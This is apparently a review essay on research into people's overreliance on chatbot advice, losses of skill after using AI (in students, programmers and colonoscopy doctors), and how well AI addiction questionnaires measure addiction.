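In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8%.

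The 79.8% doesn't isolate overreliance, because the researchers didn't collect first answers and many participants would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The comparison with people who had no chatbot is more informative. They solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles it got wrong. If its presence made no difference to the rest, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

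Access to a chatbot can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the language model they used nearly always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

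Participants with AI gave fewer right answers even though they attempted more questions, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. It is less clear that they were careless. They had no warning that the AI would fail on nearly every question, and there was no penalty for mistakes in these conditions, so they had no reason to check under the cost-of-checking rule.

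In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" neither gained nor lost them money. Even with these payoffs, people with AI declined to answer only 2% to 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% without it. But answering was the better choice whenever the answer was more likely to be right than wrong, so anyone who assumed that the AI was right more than half the time would have followed it. The experiments are good evidence that people misjudge where a language model is reliable, but weaker evidence that they stop caring about its reliability.

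Expertise doesn't fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received erroneous recommendations from a language model with doctors who received error-free ones. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the error-free group and about 14 percentage points lower in the other. The newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups received AI advice, so this comparison doesn't show whether bad advice made doctors less accurate than they would have been with no advice.

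*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level participants reached without AI.

Experience may help people somewhat in rejecting wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product (not a language model). The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, so the radiologists had some reason to trust it.

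### What helps people reject wrong answers

Money and feedback had the clearest effect in these experiments. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. The researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

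Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback and found a smaller benefit. In one of their experiments, the share of right answers among people with AI rose from 10% to 17% when money was at stake, and they consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. They still did worse than people without AI, who got 33% right for the same money.

Explanations are less reliable at helping people reject wrong answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations slightly improved overall performance, but the study found no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), another large experiment found that explanations made people more likely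 to accept both right and wrong answers from a language model. Overreliance fell when the model cited sources or when its explanations of wrong answers were inconsistent. Sources give readers something to check, while an explanation from the same model may just repeat the error.

The same review describes an experiment with 400 people that tested three changes to how a chatbot presents its advice:

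- a permanent disclaimer about relying on it;
- highlighting of the words about which the model was uncertain;
- advice that implied the answer without stating it.

Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, probably because people also rejected more correct answers. Measuring only overreliance would not have revealed this. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the advice.

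Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that such measures reduced overreliance in earlier studies but often made the software less pleasant to use. The cost-of-checking rule suggests saving them for decisions where an error would have serious consequences. Warnings about AI errors may help too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, conclude from three experiments in a medical setting that such warnings make people less likely to pick up an AI's biases.

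### From the laboratory to ordinary use

All these experiments depend on the researcher knowing the right answer, and many questions people ask chatbots don't have one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that this is often true of personal and moral advice. If a user asks whether to leave her husband and follows the chatbot's suggestion, nobody can score her decision as right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues think overreliance may matter most in such cases, because uncritical agreement can shape a person's wellbeing and identity. A researcher could still test part of the process, for example by planting a false statement about divorce law in the advice and recording whether the user checks it.

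*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used a similar method for three more ordinary tasks. The researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's replies, gave participants a search engine next to the chatbot, and measured how much of the misinformation ended up in their finished work. This setup is closer to how people use chatbots than a multiple-choice test is. The researchers also logged what participants did, which can help distinguish someone who never checked from someone who checked and was still fooled.

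The stakes in the laboratory are also low. In most of the experiments that paid for accuracy, participants could gain or lose a few cents per question, so a rate of overreliance measured there may not apply to a doctor or an accountant. Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, since even small payments had some effect. But people at work rarely find out straight away whether an answer was right, whereas Shaw and Nave's paid participants did. Many people at work are also in a hurry, although a 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong answers.

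Experimenters also make the AI wrong far more often than it usually is, because its errors would otherwise be too rare to learn much from. The analyst's chatbot is wrong 4% of the time, so 100 questions would give only about three cases in which his first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore picked reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, although their classifier was 86% accurate on the full set. People who keep seeing errors can learn to be suspicious, especially if they get feedback. Someone whose chatbot has been right for weeks has less reason to check the next answer, so they may accept an error that a participant in an experiment would catch.

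This problem grows as models improve. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three more advanced models. All three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated how often people would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer. It put the risk at nearly 10% for GPT-4o, then a leading model, and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The estimate assumes people rely on confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong, so it reflects how often each model makes confident errors more than how well people spot them.

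The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, because a model that rarely makes obvious mistakes makes mostly subtle ones. Suppose a new version of the analyst's chatbot is wrong 1% of the time instead of 4%, but a check catches only 30% of its errors instead of 75%. If he checks everything, the share of answers with an uncaught error falls only from 1% to 0.7%. A five-minute check is then worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about 1,670 minutes, ten times the old threshold. He would be right to check less often, but for a high-stakes decision he would need a better check, such as comparing the figures with the companies' own accounts.

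## Testing whether people can still do the task without AI

People who use a chatbot for a task may forget how to do it or never learn, even if every answer the chatbot gives is right. To detect this instrumental dependence, researchers have to test people without the chatbot.

The test is whether people do worse without AI than they would have done if they had never used it. Comparing their work with and without AI isn't enough to show this. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, found that 181 university students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI. Even with identical tasks, a gap might only show that AI is useful, just as a carpenter works more slowly without a power saw.

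A researcher needs two groups, one that uses AI for a while and one that does the same work without it. Both groups then do a new task without AI. Assigning people at random makes it likely that the groups started out equally able, and a test at the beginning can check this. Testing both groups again without AI some weeks later shows whether any difference lasts.

If the AI group does worse, its members may have lost a skill, failed to learn one, or needed time to readjust. The table below gives invented test scores out of 100 for someone who used AI for six months.

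| | Before using AI | First day without it | After a week without it | Similar person who never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | 80 | 60 | 62 | Stays at 80 |
| Skill never learned | 20 | 30 | 32 | Rises from 20 to 70 |
| Passing dip | 80 | 60 | 79 | Stays at 80 |

On the first day, a lost skill looks the same as a passing dip, so a study that tests people only once can't tell them apart. A skill never learned is easy to miss for a different reason. The user's score goes up, and only the comparison with someone who never used AI reveals the problem. (The line between a loss and a dip isn't sharp, because people can relearn most skills. What matters is how long that takes and what could go wrong in the meantime.)

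The comparison group also has to avoid AI, because using it makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any loss of skill. This is hard to enforce. In a pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

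### People who are still learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms at one large school in Turkey. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and the rest without AI. The plain chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the plain chatbot got grades 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The tutor group did about as well as pupils who had practised without AI.

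Since the researchers assigned pupils at random, the plain chatbot very probably caused the lower grades. The pupils were still learning the material, so they seem never to have learned the skill. With the tutor version, practice grades more than doubled, but pupils showed no clear gain in what they could do alone. A school that judged either chatbot by practice grades would have badly overestimated how much pupils learned from it. Pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

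Shen and Tamkin found a similar effect in adults. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.) The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user scored below roughly three-quarters of the other group. With only 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

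The quiz came straight after the tasks and tested whether people could explain concepts, read code and find errors in it. It did not ask them to write code. The results are good evidence that the AI group understood the library less well that day, but we don't know whether they would have written worse programs a month later.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students did better on a test without AI if they had been allowed to use it while learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, and about two-thirds of that group did. On the test, the whole group allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the other students, and it was still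 5.1 points ahead a week later. Some students in this group broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

The results may differ because the AI took over different work. Bastani and colleagues' pupils could ask the chatbot to solve the kind of problem that would later appear in the exam. The undergraduates could ask theirs to draft their essays, but the tests were about facts and concepts. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so the chatbot left them more time to learn what the tests covered. This doesn't explain why the essays they wrote without AI a week later were also clearer and more relevant than the other group's.

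Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments, and calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average combines ordinary chatbots with systems designed to teach, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular one. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner (−0.19 for Bastani and colleagues' plain chatbot), while the gains often came from designs that used AI as a coach. Fan describes a trial in which 968 adults practised expressing empathy while an AI assessed their attempts, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

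An AI tutor doesn't always help much. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested more than 6,000 middle-school pupils a week after they had practised maths. Adding an AI tutor to the practice software brought only marginally significant gains, mainly when pupils also had to work towards three correct answers in a row. The comparison group used the same software without the tutor, so the trial measures what AI adds to a good teaching program, not how it compares with ordinary homework.

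Few experiments have followed people for longer than a week. Fan reports one by Barcaui (2025), in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared beginners who learned to program with and without a code generator. When neither group had the generator, they did about equally well. A week later, the group that had used it did slightly better, though this could have been chance.

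These experiments include very few of the people who use AI to study. Larger datasets exist, but they are weaker evidence about causes. In a June 2026 working paper that FutureEd calls "Faster Completion, Less Learning", Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. According to Fan, after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their scores rose when they were unsupervised but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. Other changes over those years could have contributed, but it is hard to think of one that would both raise unsupervised scores and lower supervised ones.

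Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and distinguished those who used AI in place of practice from those who used it to support practice. According to Fan's summary, heavier reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains only in the first group. Yao points out that a programmer from each group could submit the same code when using AI, so their submissions alone wouldn't show who had learned more. Supervised contests that ban AI do seem to show the difference.

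### A loss or a passing dip

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 73% and 11% for the others. Wrong answers from the AI can't explain the difference, because the researchers had given it the solutions to the first 12 problems.

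Part of that gap came from excluding people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI. The rule removed 25% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group lost far more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues fixed this in their second experiment by testing everyone before giving anyone AI. The gap shrank from 0.42 to 0.19 standard deviations (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap (76% against 89%).

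The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions, and it shows a small but probably real effect, though it is less clear what kind. People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group hadn't lost the skill. Some of the comparison group may have learned something the AI group didn't, because they had just practised on 11 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Or the AI group may have been reluctant to start working by hand, especially since they weren't paid for right answers. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could build up over months of use. To find out, they would have to test people who had used AI for months, then retest them after a few days without it.

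Their data also show why it is risky to compare people who use AI in different ways. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. This difference may not mean that asking for hints protects learning, because the people who did so may have been better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start. That was probably true of the 37 people who had access to AI but said they hadn't used it. They solved 89%, well above the comparison group's 77%, although neither group had had any help from AI.

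The same caution applies to Shen and Tamkin's finding that seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had the AI write all their code averaged 39%. It also applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Fan notes that none of the trials in her review randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. Researchers can randomly give some people a chatbot that only gives hints, but those people can still use it lazily.

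### Experienced doctors

Researchers can only study the loss of a skill in people who once had it. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors performed colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

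If AI caused the drop, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who went without AI throughout. The patients may have changed, for example if doctors started using AI for those who seemed most likely to have adenomas. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could only adjust for what they had recorded. And since AI was still in use at the centres, we can't tell from the study whether the doctors had lost a skill or had just become less attentive whenever the AI was off.

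*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the before-and-after difference for the less experienced doctors was close to zero.

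Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary and would disappear some time after doctors stopped using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI. Their detection rate didn't rise while they were using it, so it may have helped them little. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases. They might have improved more without AI, and this study would not have detected that. Some of them also did very few procedures in the last phase.

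Two other studies are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although growing experience could again have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. A trial far more informative than any of these would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it for several months.

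The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes experts lose what they know. The surveys that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed suggest that skills erode, but people may feel less capable without having become so.

### When a lost skill is a harm

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Few people can still light a fire without matches, and hardly anyone minds. Two well-known arguments in philosophy help explain when it is reasonable to rely on other people or on tools.

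In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is often rational to believe things without having the evidence for them. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the research, and many couldn't assess it if they tried. They have good reason to think that experts have good reasons, and Hardwig held that this is enough. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with worse beliefs. Even experts depend on each other this way, as in Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or checked every part of it.

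The main objection is that people who can't judge an expert's reasons may not be able to judge who is an expert either, so they risk trusting whoever sounds most confident. The philosopher Alvin Goldman replied in 2001 that a layperson can still look at an expert's track record, at whether other experts agree and at signs of bias. Chatbot users can do some of this too. But a track record is only useful if someone can tell when the expert was wrong, so Hardwig's argument can justify one person giving up a skill but not everyone giving up the same one.

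Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in "The Extended Mind" (1998), arguing that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, which someone with a healthy memory would recall. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents should count among his beliefs. Their conditions were that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without a second thought. He had also accepted the information when he wrote it down, but they were unsure whether this was essential.

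If they are right, testing someone without the tool doesn't reveal their "real" ability, any more than testing them after a blow to the head would. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can constantly affect a person's thinking without being part of it. In their view, Otto's notebook is just something he reads. A chatbot is a weaker candidate than the notebook because it produces answers its user has never seen, let alone accepted. Trusting those answers automatically is also how people come to accept wrong ones. Whichever side is right, Otto can't find the museum without his notebook.

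These arguments suggest two questions to ask about a lost skill, and what they leave out suggests two more:

1. **Will the tool be available when the person needs it?** Otto's notebook can replace his memory only as long as he has it. A chatbot may be unavailable because of an outage, a price rise, an employer's ban or an exam. The Polish doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without AI, so any loss of skill would have affected their patients.
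2. **Does the person need the skill to catch the tool's errors?** This follows from the objection to Hardwig. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap between their groups in questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to supervise an AI. A colleague could do the checking instead, but only if the colleague still has the skill.
3. **Is the person meant to be learning?** Hardwig's layperson isn't trying to become a doctor, and Otto isn't training his memory. A student is in a different position, because the answers she hands in are worth little to anyone and the point is that she learns to produce them. She may also need the skill to learn the next one, as with fractions and algebra.
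4. **Does the person value the skill?** Someone who speaks Italian with her grandmother may be sorry to lose it, even if a translation app never makes a mistake. In a survey by Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, some young adults linked a sense of fading abilities to feelings of inadequacy.

The contented programmer may be able to rely on having AI at work and may not miss writing code by hand, so the second question matters most for her. Forgetting the exact syntax of commands she rarely uses would be a very small loss, but losing the ability to spot faulty code would be an important one if nobody else checks the code, even if she is as productive as ever.

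A skill can also matter for one person and not for another. An accountant who has forgotten long division always has a calculator, can tell when a total looks wrong and doesn't want to divide by hand. His daughter has the same calculator, but she is studying division at school and would learn less if she let it do her homework.

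## Checking what an addiction questionnaire measures

Researchers can give people tasks to test whether they accept wrong answers or have lost a skill. It is harder to watch someone lose control of their use over months, so most studies of AI addiction rely on questionnaires. Dagnino and colleagues found in their review of 37 studies that a questionnaire's title is a poor guide to its content, so anyone judging such a study has to read the questions. If a contented programmer who uses AI all day without harm would agree with an item, agreement with it is not evidence of addiction.

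### Six components and a change of noun

Many of these questionnaires draw on the *components model*, which the British psychologist Mark Griffiths published in 2005. He named six features that he thought addictions to drugs and to activities have in common:

- *Salience*: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
- *Mood modification*: the person uses it to feel better, for example to get excited or to calm down.
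- *Tolerance*: they need more of it to get the same effect.
- *Withdrawal*: they feel bad when they have to stop or cut down.
- *Conflict*: it causes trouble with other people or with work, or the person feels torn about it.
- *Relapse*: they go back to the old pattern after stopping or cutting down.

The programmer could easily agree with questions about the first three. She thinks about AI a lot because it is her job, she feels good when it helps her solve a problem, and she uses it more than last year because she has found more uses for it. She might even report withdrawal if an outage just before a deadline had upset her.

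King and Delfabbro report that Griffiths and a co-author argued that any activity may be addictive for a person who shows all six components of addiction. That is a fairly demanding standard, but many questionnaires add up the answers, so a high score on some components can make up for a low score on others.

None of the components refers to a particular activity, so researchers can make a new scale by changing a noun in an old one. *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)* took 18 items about Facebook and replaced "Facebook" with "Social Networks". Mennig, Tennie and Barke (2020), in *A psychometric approach to assessments of problematic use of online pornography*, turned a gaming disorder questionnaire into one on social networks and another on pornography. Some AI scales were adapted from scales for smartphones and Facebook, and the one used in *AI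 dependency and academic motivation in higher education* was based on the Internet Addiction Test.

Borrowing questions makes studies easier to compare, and some questions, such as whether someone has tried to cut down and failed, are useful for almost any habit. But a question written about one thing can lose its meaning when it is asked about another. Milton and colleagues used an item from a scale of emotional dependence to ask participants about feeling "an unbearable emptiness" when a chatbot "distances itself" from them. That would make sense about a partner, but chatbots don't usually distance themselves from users.

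### Addicted to friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues, in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, used the same method to make a spoof questionnaire. They reworded items from four published scales of social media use to be about spending time with friends. For example, according to The Psychologist, a question about spending more time on Facebook than intended became one about spending more time with friends than intended. The researchers recruited 807 people, mainly through 11 British universities, and each person responded to 37 of the reworded items.

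The researchers then classified participants using a lenient rule from research on Facebook addiction. A participant was an "addict" if they chose "neither agree nor disagree" or any level of agreement on 19 of the 37 items. By this rule, 558 people (69%) were addicted to their friends.

Much of the satirical result depends on the scoring rule. When the researchers required the same answers on all 37 items, only five people (0.62%) counted as addicts. The content of the items also matters. A statistical analysis sorted them into three groups, and the largest, with 20 items, was mostly about thinking of friends and wanting to see them. Someone could therefore count as an addict without agreeing with any item about harm. On average, participants leaned towards disagreeing with the items about disruption to their lives (2.37 on a scale from 1 to 5) and towards agreeing with those in the largest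 group (3.34).

More worryingly, the questionnaire passed most of the checks that researchers normally use to validate an addiction scale. People's scores were fairly stable over four weeks, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.86 for the three groups of items. People who spent more time with friends scored higher, as did those who took more risks with their health. These results alone could lead a reader to conclude that friend addiction is real.

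The spoof doesn't rule out social media addiction. A question that is useless for one behaviour may be useful for another, just as wanting whisky first thing in the morning means something different from wanting tea. Some of the items would also describe a real problem if they were true, such as damaging one's job or studies by spending too much time with friends. And the method doesn't always classify people as addicted. Satchell and colleagues cite an earlier satirical study in which regular players of Star Wars card and miniature games did not qualify. Still, their own study is good evidence that the usual validation can't distinguish a disorder from an ordinary pleasure.

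### Addicted to nose spray

*Does nose spray addiction exist?* (Lakatos, Koltai and colleagues, 2025) is a serious study. Decongestant sprays can make the lining of the nose swell again as the drug wears off, so people keep spraying. The researchers interviewed 20 Hungarian speakers who had used such sprays for an average of 15 years, and found all six of Griffiths's components of addiction in the interviews. Participants kept supplies everywhere so they wouldn't run out. One often pulled over while driving to use her drops. Most had tried several times to quit, and 18 of the 20 considered themselves addicted.

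Lakatos and colleagues make a good case that these people have a real problem, though a critic of the components model could treat this as another absurd result. Nearly all the participants had trouble sleeping without the spray, some had lost part of their sense of smell, and many were ashamed that they couldn't stop. The model was useful here because it led researchers to notice this problem.

It is less clear that the problem is addiction. Most of the withdrawal symptoms came from a blocked nose, and several participants just wanted to breathe and would gladly have given up the spray for anything else that worked. They resemble the pain patient who is physically dependent on her medicine. But some participants also fit the definition of addiction fairly well, since they kept failing to stop and continued using the spray despite the harm. Lakatos and colleagues leave the classification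 open, and suggest both a residual category for substances in DSM-5 and the framework of behavioural addiction. The six components can't distinguish addiction from physical dependence, because a person with either condition could report all of them.

The researchers were also likely to find the components because they had based their interview questions on them. The lead author, who conducted the interviews, acknowledges that she had been dependent on nose spray herself and suspected that the condition involved addiction.

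A scale for AI has a similar history. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 Chinese students who had rated themselves as highly dependent on AI for *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*. They based their interview outline partly on Griffiths's model and existing addiction scales. They reported salience, tolerance, withdrawal and relapse among the main features of AI dependence, but the students might have described something else if the questions had been more open.

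### Components that come with enthusiasm

Some of the six components may be signs of enthusiasm. In *Differentiating Computer-related Addictions And High Engagement*, Charlton and Danforth (2004) reviewed two studies, one of computing in general and one of an online role-playing game. Both studies used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. In both, questions about euphoria, tolerance and thinking about the activity a lot seemed to indicate high engagement rather than addiction.

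Charlton and Danforth (2007), in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, found support for the same distinction among 442 players. They call euphoria, tolerance and frequent thoughts about the game (cognitive salience) *peripheral criteria*. The *core criteria*, which do indicate addiction, are conflict, withdrawal, relapse and letting the game take over daily life (behavioral salience). The programmer may think about AI as often as the man with the nightly role-play habit, but only the role-player gives up sleep and work for it.

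The distinction between core and peripheral criteria affects how many people a study counts as addicted. Keen players agree with the peripheral criteria far more readily than with the core ones, so a scale that weights all the criteria equally will wrongly include many people who just like the game.

Experts on gaming have come to a similar view. In a survey published in 2021, Castro-Calvo and colleagues asked 29 of them to rate proposed criteria for gaming disorder over several rounds. The panel agreed that tolerance and playing to improve one's mood don't help distinguish problem gaming from ordinary gaming, and favoured criteria such as impaired control and functional impairment. The survey is a useful record of clinical and research opinion, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier research, which many of the experts probably knew.

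According to Lakatos and colleagues, a 2023 study of social media by Fournier and colleagues found that the six components did not form a single whole. Salience and tolerance formed a separate group, which was unrelated to any of the psychological symptoms measured. Amendola reanalysed the data and rejected these conclusions, but Fournier and colleagues stand by them, so the dispute is unresolved.

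The scale by Chen and colleagues offers a further test, this time with AI. Its 20 items are grouped into four dimensions. One is called "uncontrollability", but the researchers say it combines salience with tolerance and includes frequent use. If Charlton and Danforth are right, this dimension should correlate more strongly with heavy use than with distress. The table shows how each dimension correlated with use and loneliness in a sample of 687 students, and with depression and wellbeing in a sample of 892.

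| Dimension | Frequency of AI use | Loneliness | Depression | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncontrollability" | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Mood modification | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Negative impact | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.15 |

The results fit the prediction fairly well. "Uncontrollability" and mood modification had stronger links with how often students used AI, while withdrawal and negative impact had stronger links with loneliness and depression, though even "uncontrollability" had some association with depression. The students answered all the questions in one sitting, so we can't tell what caused what. The frequent users may mostly have been enthusiastic, but a reader who took the name "uncontrollability" literally would think they had lost control.

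### Sorting the questions in AI scales

Questions in AI scales can be about how much people use AI, how much they like or trust it, what worries them, how attached they are, whether they have lost control, or whether their lives have suffered. The table gives a shortened example of each. Two come from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Milton and colleagues reworded to cover all chatbots. They also used the item on attachment. *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* gives examples from the five-item Dependence on AI scale. The others come from the 22-item AIDep-22 scale, as described in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* and, for the item on trust, *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*.

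| Subject | Item, shortened | Scale | Who might agree without being addicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Gives almost all academic tasks to AI | AIDep-22 | A busy student whose course allows it |
| Liking | Becomes fully absorbed when using a chatbot | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | The contented programmer |
| Trust | Prefers AI's explanations to independent effort | AIDep-22 (nine-item version) | A student with a confusing textbook |
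| Worry | Fears being left behind without AI | Dependence on AI | A student whose classmates all use it |
| Attachment | Feels emotionally dependent on chatbots | Affective Dependence Scale | Someone who finds chatbots comforting and is otherwise doing well |
| Lost control | Has tried to cut down but never for long | AIDep-22 | Someone whose new job requires AI |
| Impairment | Loses sleep through excessive use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Someone who stayed up to meet a few deadlines |

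Addiction requires both loss of control and impairment, so only the questions about those two bear directly on it. Even the answers to those questions can have innocent explanations. The other five subjects can be worth studying for their own sake.

The five-item Dependence on AI scale is mainly about worry. One item concerns feeling "unprotected" without access to AI. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026) describes the scale's content as insecurity, a need for reassurance and fear for one's competence, and cautions against reading scores as a measure of addiction or clinical impairment. Among the 1,451 students in the study, scores in January had no significant direct link with anxiety symptoms in June. A student could score highly because she is in a competitive field where most people use AI, and her worry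 might be reasonable.

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes closer to measuring addiction. Besides absorption and constant thoughts about chatbots, it covers lost sleep, delayed tasks and loss of interest in other activities. Researchers would learn more by reporting the answers to those three questions separately than by adding up all the answers.

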